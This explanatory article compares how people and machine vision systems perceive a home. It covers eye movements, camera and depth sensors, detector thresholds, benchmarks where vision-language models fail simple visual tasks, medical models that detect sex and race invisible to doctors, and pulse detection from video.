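# Differences between human and machine perception, and what they imply for trusting vision systems in homes

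## How do people and machines see a room?

A vision system is a camera or other sensor together with the software that turns its signal into descriptions or actions. Many homes already have one, such as a robot vacuum that steers around furniture, a robot mower, or a security camera that sends an alert when somebody comes up the path. Several companies are also building humanoid robots for household chores. People and vision systems can face the same room and detect different things. Both have blind spots, which are kinds of things they regularly fail to detect, and a person's blind spots are a poor guide to a machine's. How far a household can trust a vision system depends on where its perception differs from a person's, and the differences begin with how each interprets light.

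In an example kitchen, a drinking glass stands on the worktop, a dog lies by the table, a charging cable runs across the floor, and a glass door leads to the garden.

### What a person takes in

Someone who walks into this kitchen sees only a small part of it sharply at any moment, despite having the impression of seeing all of it at once, in colour and in detail. Really sharp vision comes only from the fovea, a tiny region of the retina that covers about as much of the scene as a thumbnail at arm's length, according to *Perception and Action in Sports*. Further out, the cone cells that serve colour and detail become more than ten times sparser, as Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) explain in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, and the brain also devotes a disproportionate share of its visual cortex to the centre. In the periphery, shapes blur, colours become harder to tell apart and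 neighbouring objects interfere with one another, but sensitivity to motion remains high. A person looking at the glass will therefore probably notice the dog getting up, but may see the cable, which never moves, only as a faint line or not at all.

The eye compensates by moving. About three times a second it makes a fast jump, called a saccade, then rests for some 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*. The jump lasts 20 to 50 milliseconds, during which the brain takes in very little. Beatson and colleagues describe recordings of someone making a peanut butter sandwich, in which the eyes nearly always pause on the jar, the knife, the bread or the hands, and never land on large parts of the surroundings. The person uses what each glance provides for the current step, then forgets most of it. Memory from one glance to the next holds perhaps three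 or four objects. This works because the room stays put, so anyone who needs to know where the glass is can look again.

Attention guides where people look, and it is limited. In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025) had volunteers make tea and a sandwich in a laboratory laid out like a home while counting backwards. During the tea-making, volunteers' eyes reached an object an average of 0.18 seconds before their hands did when they counted in ones, but only 0.08 seconds before when they counted in threes. Across both tasks, counting in threes also made them look more often at things irrelevant to the task. The lead times come from only ten people in each condition, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it makes sense that the lead would shrink when the counting was harder.

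People also rely on expectation when they look at a room. A lifetime of handling objects has taught them that a drinking glass is hard, hollow and easy to break, and that a frame with a handle on one side usually has a pane in it, even when the pane is too clean to see. Some of this knowledge affects how things look. Familiar objects appear tinted towards their usual colour, and Beatson and colleagues report that the effect is stronger in peripheral vision, where the signal is weaker. People also learn how an object in peripheral vision will look once they turn their eyes to it. In one experiment that Beatson and colleagues describe, researchers secretly changed the size of a disc by 10 per cent during participants' rapid eye movements towards it. Within a single session, how big the disc looked to participants in peripheral vision had shifted to match the change.

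Researchers disagree about how to explain people's impression that they see a rich, complete scene. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people confuse being able to look at something with already having it in view. Beatson and colleagues think that the brain does construct some of the missing detail, by extending outwards what the centre of vision picks up and by filling in from past experience. On either account, when someone crossing a kitchen feels they have seen the whole room, that feeling is weak evidence that they looked at the floor.

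### What the sensors measure

An ordinary camera measures how much red, green and blue light arrives at each point of its chip and stores the result as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. It has no fovea, so it records the corners of the picture about as finely as the middle, in every frame and whatever the task. It records only what is in its field of view, the angle within which an eye or camera receives light at one moment. If a dog is lying outside that angle, no software can recover it from the picture.

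The software may also discard much of what the camera records. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) studies small models for cheap devices, using images at a size of 640 pixels. Suppose a picture spans three metres of kitchen floor and the cable is six millimetres thick. The cable would be eight pixels thick in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, but only about one pixel thick if the photograph were shrunk to a width of 640.

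None of these numbers gives a distance. For that a robot needs a depth sensor, a device that measures distance by laser, projected light or two cameras. Some lasers and light sensors time the return of a pulse: light takes about 20 billionths of a second to reach a wall three metres away and come back. Other devices project a pattern and measure how the surfaces in the room distort it. A pair of cameras works more like a pair of eyes. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other, and the distance is then

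distance = (focal length × separation of the cameras) ÷ shift,

so nearby objects shift a lot and distant ones hardly at all. Every one of these methods needs light from the surface in question, which is why a clean glass door can come out as open space.

Robinson, Tidd and colleagues (2023) write in *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* that cameras combining colour and depth became easily available with Microsoft's Kinect in 2010. They call the resulting geometry "2.5D". The sensor measures only one distance in each direction, so it captures the front of a drinking glass but not the back.

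Household machines combine these parts in different ways, and designs vary a good deal between models.

| Sensor | What it measures | Usual carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Red, green and blue light at each pixel | Security cameras, humanoids, many vacuums, newer mowers |
| Depth sensor | Distance to a surface in each direction | Many vacuums (often a spinning laser), some mowers and humanoids |
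| Camera with infrared lamp | Reflected infrared light, as a grey picture in the dark | Most security cameras |
| Passive infrared sensor | Changes in heat as a warm body crosses the view | Many battery-powered security cameras |
| Bumper switch | Contact with an obstacle | Vacuums, mowers |
| Downward-facing sensor | Whether the floor continues | Vacuums |
| Boundary wire or satellite receiver | The machine's position on the lawn | Mowers |
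| Touch and joint sensors | Pressure on the fingers, angle of each joint | Humanoids |

A robot vacuum whose only sensor is a bumper detects a glass door by hitting it. This method works well for doors at walking pace or slower, but it works poorly for cables.

Humanoid robots carry the most ambitious sets of sensors. 1X's *NEO*, which is about as tall as an adult, has four microphones and two wide-angle cameras that work as a stereo pair, and its maker's specifications include no laser. Figure, another company, puts an extra camera in each palm of its Figure 03 because the main cameras can lose sight of the hand when the robot reaches into a cabinet. It also claims that the fingertips register a force of three grams. Touch matters here because a camera cannot easily show whether a wet glass has begun to slip. These machines are very new to homes. 1X (2026) announced full-scale production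 in April 2026 and planned the first customer deliveries for that year. For chores that NEO has not learned, the company offers teleoperation, in which a remote person controls the robot and interprets the room from what its cameras show.

### From numbers to a label, a sentence or a movement

To recognise a dog in a grid of numbers, the software first has to find features, patterns in the numbers that help to tell one thing from another. Engineers used to design these by hand, with rules for edges and corners, but most systems now learn them. Robinson and colleagues date the change to 2012, when a learned system succeeded in the ImageNet competition, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. A neural network passes the image through many layers of simple arithmetic. The early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to combinations of these, such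 as an ear or the rim of a glass.

The network learns from images that people have collected and labeled with the right answers. The training program runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more images, many thousands of times. The public collection behind Sandireddy's detectors contains 17,221 training images, with boxes marking fire and smoke. The network learns from these labeled examples rather than from a written definition of smoke. The labels also limit what the finished detectors can report. These detectors have only two categories, fire and smoke, so they can report a dog only by mistaking it for one of them.

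Three kinds of model matter in the home, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by what they put out.

An object detector outputs boxes, each with a position in the picture, a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For the kitchen, it might return "dog, 0.92" with the coordinates of a rectangle by the table, but nothing about whether the dog is in the way.

A vision-language model, which papers also call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text and answers in text. Asked what someone could trip over in the kitchen, it might mention the dog and the cable. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts how such a model and a person look at a scene. A person looks, forms a guess, and moves their eyes to check it. The model converts the image once into a fixed sequence of tokens, small packets of numbers that it processes alongside the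 words. It can still change how much weight it gives each token as it works towards an answer, and Zhang and colleagues treat whether this amounts to looking again as an open question for experiments to settle. Given only a single photograph, the model cannot change the viewpoint to see what is behind the glass.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to models that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes systems that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. In the design described in *DAM-VLA* (2026), a vision model turns the camera image into visual tokens, and the instruction, such as "pick up the glass", becomes language tokens. A large language model processes both and produces two sets of numbers. One selects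 which of several specialised action models to use, and the other specifies what that model should do. Some vision-language-action models produce commands up to 50 times a second.

Examples for this third kind are harder to get, because a captioned photograph of a glass doesn't show how to grip it. Developers need demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task, often controlled remotely by a person. Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe these as expensive and difficult to scale. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), OpenVLA, a widely used open model, learned from 970,000 demonstrations. That is probably fewer than the number of objects a person has picked up by the age of ten.

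### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

A vision system can miss something that is there or raise a false alarm by reporting something that is not. If the software in a robot vacuum misses a cable, the vacuum may drag it into its brush. A false alarm may make the vacuum swerve around a dark line of grout, or lead a security camera to report a second dog when it sees a reflection in a glass door. Anyone can check a detector for both errors by comparing the boxes it draws around objects with what is in the room. A vision-language-action model need not output a list of objects, so a miss may become apparent only when a robot arm knocks over a glass.

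The number of errors of each kind depends partly on the detector's confidence threshold. The software usually discards every box that scores below it. Suppose the kitchen picture yields four boxes: the dog at 0.92, the drinking glass at 0.55, the cable at 0.35, and the line of grout, labelled "cable", at 0.30. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector reports the dog and the glass but misses the cable. At 0.25, it finds the cable but raises a false alarm over the grout. A threshold of 0.33 would get everything right, but only because the cable scored higher than the grout in this picture. Over thousands of pictures, the scores of real and falsely detected objects overlap, so lowering the threshold to reduce misses also increases false alarms.

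Sandireddy's data show that lowering a detector's confidence threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3 per cent of the images that contained fire or smoke and raised an alarm on 0.7 per cent of those that contained neither. At 0.25, it missed 4.3 per cent and raised false alarms on 2.4 per cent. The things it mistook for fire included a warm wall lamp in a bedroom. For some images of small or distant fires, the detector produced no box even at a confidence of 0.001, so no usable threshold would catch them. The same threshold can also give different results in different models. At 0.5, the second detector missed only 8.4 per cent. A score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that a detector is right half the time. That depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence scores match how often it is right.

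The best threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. For a vacuum, a false alarm leaves a strip of floor unswept, while a miss can mean a chewed cable, so a low threshold makes sense. A security camera with the same threshold would alert its owner every time the dog crossed the kitchen, and after a week the owner might stop reading the alerts. Most systems keep one fixed threshold. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes lowering it automatically whenever the picture is poor. The proposal is meant for detecting half-visible pedestrians in automated driving, but a kitchen at dusk poses the same problem.

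All of these figures hold only for images like the ones that produced them. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a system was trained on and those it processes in use. Sandireddy warns that a carefully chosen threshold may stop working when the cameras, scenes or weather change. Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe a related problem for robots: models trained on pictures from the web may transfer badly to robot tasks, and robots differ in which sensors they carry and where these are mounted. Distribution shift can also occur in an ordinary kitchen. People mostly photograph dogs in decent light, from standing or sitting height, with the face in the picture. A robot vacuum's camera sits a few centimetres above the floor and often operates in the evening with one lamp on, so its images of the same dog show mainly legs and some fur.

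## What do people see easily that machines miss?

Most people can look at a photograph of three egg trays and work out within seconds how many eggs the trays would hold. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a question that adults find easy and vision-language models still struggle with. The same models do well on much harder material. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 per cent on a set of college-level questions with pictures but solved only about half of the paper's own puzzles, which are based on material for children under 12.

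Researchers have documented for some years that machines miss things people see easily. Zhang and colleagues describe the questions in BlindTest, a 2024 benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), as so simple that a sighted person never gets them wrong. Models now do well on several other benchmarks from that period, and three research groups published harder ones in 2026.

### Three tests from 2026

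BabyVision, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in January, has 388 puzzles of 22 kinds, including mazes, folded paper, hidden cubes and find-the-difference pictures. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 per cent. Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 in each group, took a shorter version of 20 puzzles. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, so the comparison by age is rough.

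Zhang and colleagues built ActiveVision, which appeared in July, around tasks that nobody can do at a glance. It has 85 images, five for each of 17 tasks. A program draws the shapes, so the correct answer is known exactly, and an image generator then turns the drawing into something like a photograph. A tangle of loops becomes ropes on driftwood, for example. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent and took about 34 seconds per image. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got nine of the 85 right, or 10.6 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got three. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 got two right when shown the image and two when given only the question.

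HumanSightBench is much larger, with 2,876 questions. Su and colleagues required each question to have a single answer that a person could find in the picture but could not guess from the wording. Three adults, who could zoom in, then had to solve it independently within 60 seconds. If any of them failed, the team rewrote or dropped the question, unless a further review attributed the failure to a slip. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored highest of the eight models, with 65.6 per cent, just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9. The weakest scored 24.0.

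| Benchmark | Questions | People | Best model | How the models were marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 388 | 94.1% (16 adults) | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | Average of three runs |
| ActiveVision | 85 | 96.1% (3 people) | 10.6% (GPT-5.5) | One answer, exact match |
| HumanSightBench | 2,876 | Three people had to solve each question | 65.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Correct if any of three tries was right |

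The last column matters because a model that gets a question right once and wrong twice still earns full credit on HumanSightBench. Its accuracy on a single try could therefore be as low as a third of its score. For GPT-6 Astra, that puts single-try accuracy between 21.9 and 65.6 per cent. This is the relevant figure for somebody at home who asks a question once and doesn't know the answer.

### Counting, following a rope and matching a shape

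One HumanSightBench picture is full of coloured rings, and the task is to count those that are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106. In three tries, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Qwen-3.8-Max answered 39, 34 and 28, and Kimi K2.6 never got above 20. A person who lost count would probably be off by a few, and would know they had lost count. The models' written reasoning lists coordinates region by region, as if they had measured something, but their totals change from one try to the next.

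This item may somewhat overstate people's ability. Counting 106 rings in 60 seconds means counting nearly two a second, and the protocol was supposed to exclude questions that need extensive manual counting. But the models did badly on counting in general. Counting had the lowest average score of the benchmark's 21 skills, and no model solved more than 27.5 per cent of the 131 counting questions, even with three tries. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed on the same 61.8 per cent of the counting questions.

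The models also tend to undercount. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' answers with the true numbers on eight counting tasks and found that the shortfall grew as the pictures became more crowded. We would expect this if the models estimate from a picture's general look instead of counting item by item.

ActiveVision tests tracing with a photograph of a tangled rope that has a green "S" at one end. The task is to follow the rope to the far end and read off the labelled points on the way. A person follows the rope by eye and, at each crossing, continues in the direction the rope was already going. Zhang and colleagues looked at 18 runs by five models on three tasks of this type. No run traced the whole route correctly, and most had gone wrong by the first or second step. Someone who follows a rope and slips at a difficult crossing would usually get further, so the models were probably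 guessing from the start.

A BabyVision puzzle shows such an error in Gemini's reasoning. Three winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini confidently described the cup's line as curving down the left side, running along the bottom and going up to the green bin, but the line ends at the blue bin. Gemini had switched lines at a crossing, so it swapped the destinations of the cup and the apple core.

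Newer models seem to be much better at this. On HumanSightBench's 25 line-tracing questions, GPT-6 Astra solved 84 per cent within three tries, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 28 per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not test either model, so the ActiveVision scores may not describe the models on sale now.

The third item is about comparing shapes. Beige fabric patches lie scattered over a piece of linen, and a sheet of brown paper next to it shows one outline. The task is to count the patches that have exactly that outline. People look from the outline to a patch, and look back if they are unsure. All three participants got all five pictures of this kind right, and no model got more than one.

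Two related tasks involve finding which parts of two panels differ. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 missed 73 per cent of the real differences and reported a difference in 21 per cent of the identical parts. At medium reasoning effort and above, it missed every real difference and raised no false alarms. The extra reasoning had the same effect as raising a detector's confidence threshold until it reports nothing. If such a model compares two photographs of a shelf and reports no change, that is very weak evidence that nothing has changed.

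### When models can write their own vision code

Models can also work on a picture indirectly, by writing a program that crops it, separates the colours or measures the outlines. Zhang and colleagues gave the 85 images to three coding agents, which are systems that let a model write code, run it and inspect the results. Each did far better than the same model without tools:

| Model | Without tools | As a coding agent |
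|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |

The gains were largest where a simple calculation could replace looking. To match the fabric patches, a program can cut out the template and lay it over each patch. The agents solved between 43 and 66 per cent of the comparison tasks. Tracing was much harder to turn into code. Out of 25 tracing images, the agent with GPT-5.5 solved one, the agent with Opus 4.8 solved three and the agent with Fable 5 solved ten. All three scored zero on the tangled loops.

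In one image, beads and strands on cobblestones form a network, and the task is to count the areas it encloses. The agent's code separated the network from the background by colour but confused parts of it with the cracks between the stones, and the agent answered 12 instead of 10. In a hedge maze, the code treated a shadowed piece of hedge as a path and so connected two openings that have no route between them. The agent then drew its route on the picture, looked at the result, and accepted it. A person would have seen the line going through the hedge. Code can take measurements for a model, but someone still has to check whether they make sense. The models were bad at this because they perceive images poorly, which is also why they needed the code.

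It was also slow. An agent spent 12 to 15 minutes and $2.74 to $7.63 on each image. That may be acceptable for checking a wiring diagram, but hardly for a robot about to step over a cable.

### Does a single look explain the failures?

Many researchers suspect that the failures stem from vision-language models converting an image into tokens only once. Chen and colleagues add a "verbalization bottleneck" to this explanation. They argue that models translate the image into something like language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language cannot express. The translation preserves "a red car on a road" but loses the exact curve of an edge or the exact point where two lines cross.

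A fair amount of evidence fits the idea that the models lack some of the visual information they need. If they had all of it, more reasoning should help, but it helped very little. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting increased the cost per image nearly a hundredfold and its ActiveVision score from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent. For Fable 5, spending 31 times as much brought no improvement. Results on BabyVision puzzles also fit. The best models scored 68 to 70 per cent on puzzles with a rule that can be put into words, such as "each figure turns by a quarter". The best score was only 20.5 per cent on counting stacked cubes, some of them hidden.

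Chen and colleagues also trained an open model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 1,400 new puzzles, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its overall BabyVision score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent, but its score on following lines and paths fell slightly, from 10.8 to 9.6 per cent. The researchers think this is because the training mostly encourages longer written reasoning, which is of little use for following a line. That is plausible, but 1,400 puzzles may also have been too few to teach a small model to trace lines.

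Other results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. If words are the obstacle, a model that draws its answer on the picture should do better. Chen and colleagues tested this with three image generators on 280 adapted puzzles. Even without words in the answer, the best one solved only 18.3 per cent, and none drew a correct path through any maze or along any tangled line. The comparison is imperfect, because these models differ from the ones that answered in words and may just draw badly.

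Being limited to a single look also can't fully explain the failures, because the coding agents could look at an image repeatedly and enlarge any part of it. On average, they made between 18 and 26 tool calls per item that dealt with images. These extra looks probably account for some of their improvement, but even the best agent left 42 of the 85 items unsolved.

In later BabyVision results, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports that Qwen3.8-27B scores 65.7 per cent, up from 28.9 for its previous model of the same size. With a feature that the team abbreviates as "CI", presumably a code interpreter, the new model reaches 85.6 per cent. Yet it still consists of a vision encoder that feeds a language model, the design at fault according to the explanation. The figures come from the company, and BabyVision's questions have been public since January, so the training data may have included similar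 puzzles or even the same ones. The score means little if the model memorised answers, but if training on similar puzzles taught it to solve new ones, then encoding the image once cannot have destroyed the information that the puzzles depend on.

So the claim that no model of this design can do such tasks looks wrong, or at least premature. Most of the evidence fits a weaker claim, that training does little to make models preserve exact positions and outlines, and that generating text afterwards can't restore what the encoding left out. Su and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that a wrong answer may also come from misreading the question, faulty reasoning, or an error by the other AI model that marked the answers, and that their benchmark cannot separate these causes.

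### How the choice of questions affects the scores

After the human checks, Su and colleagues removed the questions that models already answered well, so the best model's score of 65.6 per cent does not mean that it gets a third of all easy visual questions wrong. Suppose a team writes 1,000 fair questions and drops the 900 that current models reliably solve. A new model that can solve those 900 and 40 of the remaining 100 would score 40 per cent on the published benchmark, but 94 per cent on the original set. It is impossible to say how far this applies to HumanSightBench, because the paper does not give the number of questions removed, the threshold for removing them or the models used. Any model used in the screening would also be at a disadvantage, because the questions it could solve were removed.

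The benchmark also excluded questions that people tended to get wrong, even if models usually got them right. Both selection steps widen the gap between human and model scores. This is a sensible way to find which skills are weak, but Su and colleagues say themselves that their scores do not estimate how often models make errors in everyday use. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often a household would run into these weaknesses.

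ActiveVision deliberately selects for irregular shapes and positions, so that no short description of the picture would contain the answer. The test is small, but the overall gap is too wide for that to matter much. With nine correct answers out of 85, GPT-5.5's true rate on such images is probably between 6 and 19 per cent, and even the top of that range is far below 96 per cent. The results for single tasks are much less certain. A model that could solve 30 per cent of the images in a task would still get zero out of five about one time in six, so GPT-5.5's zeros on 11 of the 17 tasks do not establish that it is incapable of all 11.

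Three participants are enough to show that people can do these tasks, but not to measure how much people vary. An 85-year-old with cataracts might do considerably worse, and might also be the person who most wants help sorting tablets.

As a rough check, Qwen's own figures suggest that a model can do very badly on the puzzles and still do fairly well on everyday photographs, and that a huge improvement on the puzzles need not change the photograph score very much. In Qwen's table, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 12.6 per cent on BabyVision and 73.9 on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs. Between the two 27-billion-parameter models, the BabyVision score without "CI" rose by almost 37 points, while the RealWorldQA score rose from 84.1 to 85.9.

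### From puzzles to a kitchen

The following discussion of which of these weaknesses would matter at home is inference from the underlying skills, because none of the three benchmarks has a task category for pills or charging cables.

Poor counting seems the weakness most likely to carry over, because it appears in all three benchmarks and in the newest models. Telling whether there are two tablets or three on a saucer is probably much easier for a model than counting 40 in a heap, where the ActiveVision results suggest that it would report too few. The background matters too, at least if the model uses code. Simple image-processing code needs clean edges, which tablets have when they are spread out on a plain dark tray. A patterned tablecloth could cause the same trouble as the cobblestones.

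The evidence on cables is more mixed. Working out which of five black cables behind the television belongs to the lamp is similar to the rope task. GPT-6 Astra's 84 per cent on line tracing is encouraging, but it comes from 25 questions with three tries each, so the single-try figure could be as low as 28 per cent. On BabyVision's version of the task, the best score in January was 31.6 per cent, against 89.5 for adults. A person who isn't sure can tug the cable and see what moves, which no model can do from a photograph.

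Models find one object among many more easily when it has a name and a familiar look. In the BabyVision puzzles, the task is to find the odd one out among nearly identical figures, or two figures that match exactly. The best model in January scored 26.5 per cent on the matching puzzles, and adults scored only 80. Finding the scissors in a messy drawer should be easier, because models have had vast numbers of labelled photographs of scissors to learn from. Picking out the right key from ten similar ones is more like the puzzles. Camouflage could also cause trouble. When Su and colleagues showed four leading models a panda formed by zigzag stripes, the answers were cat, tiger and fox.

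The models usually read text well, but they can report the intended word instead of the one that is printed. In one HumanSightBench picture, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". All four models whose answers Su and colleagues print gave "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. This kind of correction is harmless and even helpful on a shopping list, but on a medicine box it could turn an unfamiliar name into a more common one that looks similar. Asking again would not reveal the mistake, because the model gives the same answer every time.

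These benchmarks are a poor guide to where models have caught up with people, because many of the questions that would have shown it were removed from HumanSightBench. On the remaining questions, GPT-6 Astra scores highest on grid recognition (92.6 per cent), basic recognition (90.0, from only ten questions) and shape recognition (89.9), again with three tries. In BabyVision, no model equalled the adults on any of the 22 kinds of puzzle in January, and Qwen's later score of 85.6 per cent is still 8.5 points below theirs. Older benchmarks give better evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe MMVP, a 2024 collection of visual patterns that people could tell apart and models could not, as largely saturated, meaning that the leading models now get nearly everything right. A weakness that researchers measured in January may be gone by the time somebody buys the robot, although counting has so far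 improved much less than the other skills.

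## What do machines detect that people miss?

A person can miss something in a room because their eyes don't detect the light from it, because they have never learned to use the information, or because they are busy with something else. Machines can do better in all three cases. Home cameras already use sensors that work in the dark and software that processes every frame the same way. The clearest evidence that models use information people overlook comes from medicine, where doctors have studied the same kinds of image for decades.

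### Sex from a retina, race from an X-ray

Doctors use photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for disease, and had not thought that these images showed a patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018) trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on 13,025 others. The model predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97, meaning it had a 97% chance of giving a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would give 50%.

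Other predictions were less impressive. In the larger test group, age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years if every patient had been assigned the average age. Systolic blood pressure estimates were off by 11.4 mmHg, compared with 14.6 mmHg using the average.

Researchers still don't fully know which cues reveal a patient's sex. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that most influenced the predictions. Eye doctors examined 100 images and found that the maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. These maps came from smaller models than the one that reached 0.97, so they are only indirect evidence. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs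 using automated deep learning*, came close to it, using photographs from one of the two collections Poplin's team had used. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that their model had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5 per cent, and that the accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere. The model from Korot's team seemed to rely on the area around the fovea.

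In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method, based on 42 measurements of each eye, that correctly identifies sex in 80.4 per cent of people over 40. On average, women have a more oval optic disc, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener colour around the disc. Yamashita and colleagues compare the 80.4 per cent with an accuracy of 97 per cent for neural networks, but that figure is Poplin's AUC, not an accuracy. If the scores of men and women follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to about 91 per cent correct. The gap in accuracy that the known cues leave unexplained is therefore probably smaller than the 97 per cent figure suggests.

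X-rays produced a bigger surprise, because radiologists widely believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict the race that patients had reported for themselves, and reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays. They then tested likely explanations by changing what the models had to work with:

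| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Original X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Recorded diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at best |
| Chest X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.945–0.960 (Black patients) |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, models predicted race from one ninth of a chest X-ray, taken from the upper or middle part, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.88. Models trained on images filtered to keep only fine texture also predicted race well, though the team's own radiologists could not recognise these images as X-rays.

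Later work has suggested possible cues, but there is no agreed answer. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted race using only the number of pixels in each shade of grey, without their positions. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, conclude that the models pick up differences in how staff took the images, not in anatomy. That conclusion rests on an AI system that describes how two sets of X-rays differ, and its top answer scored only 47 per cent on the team's own benchmark. Gichoya and colleagues found that models could still predict race when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so equipment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

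A model that can predict race does not necessarily use it when diagnosing disease. Banerjee and colleagues reused the internal features of a disease-detection model to predict race and got an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* describes later research in which models trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, so the medical training had added little, if anything, to that encoding. A radiologist cannot look at the X-rays to find out whether a model uses race, because the cue is invisible to people.

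### Damaged pictures

Models have also caught up with people, and sometimes overtaken them, at recognising objects in distorted pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, so models were unlikely to have been trained on them. One covers the object with stickers, and another breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. In a dark laboratory, 19 students completed 11,400 trials in total, each time viewing a picture for 2.5 seconds and then choosing one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or bottle.

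The best model did far better than the best student on three of the distortions: the stickers, overlapping geometric shapes, and a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares. Models and people were about level on the other three, though people beat every model when the vertical lines were strongest. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it takes the best of a large group of models and the best of only 19 people. Still, people were far ahead on tests of this kind a few years earlier.

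Li and colleagues think the models succeed by using many cues, probably including the background. If stickers cover most of a bottle, a model may still identify it from the kitchen worktop behind it. This could help a home robot recognise a half-hidden object, provided the object is where such objects usually are.

A person or model that can recognise a dog through a smeared lens can't necessarily tell that the lens is smeared. People and models are about equally good at identifying types of distortion. In *DistortBench* (2026), the average person identified the type correctly 60.2 per cent of the time and the best model 61.9 per cent. A majority vote among the participants reached 65.7 per cent.

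### A pulse in the colour of a face

Some signals are too weak for anyone to see, even with training. With each heartbeat, a little more blood flows into the skin. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs green light strongly, so the skin briefly gets darker in a camera's green channel, usually by well under one per cent.

The change in skin color caused by a person's pulse can be smaller than the random noise in a single pixel, so the software first averages over many pixels. Suppose the pulse changes the green value by 0.2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, while noise makes each pixel vary by about 2. If a patch of cheek covers 10,000 pixels and their noise is independent, averaging divides the noise by 100, the square root of 10,000. This reduces the noise to about 0.02, a tenth of the change caused by the pulse.

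Doing this for every frame gives a series of averages, perhaps 30 per second. The software then removes variations that are too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat, keeping roughly 0.7 to 4 cycles per second, and finds the strongest remaining rhythm. If that is 1.2 cycles per second, the pulse is 1.2 × 60 = 72 beats per minute. The recording must contain several beats, so a single photograph is not enough.

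*Eulerian Video Magnification for Revealing Subtle Changes in the World* (Wu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that uses a similar idea to make the pulse visible. The program splits each frame into coarser and finer detail and filters the brightness at each position over time. It then amplifies the small variations and adds them back to the video, so the face on the screen turns redder and paler with every heartbeat. The method can also exaggerate tiny movements, such as the breathing of a sleeping baby.

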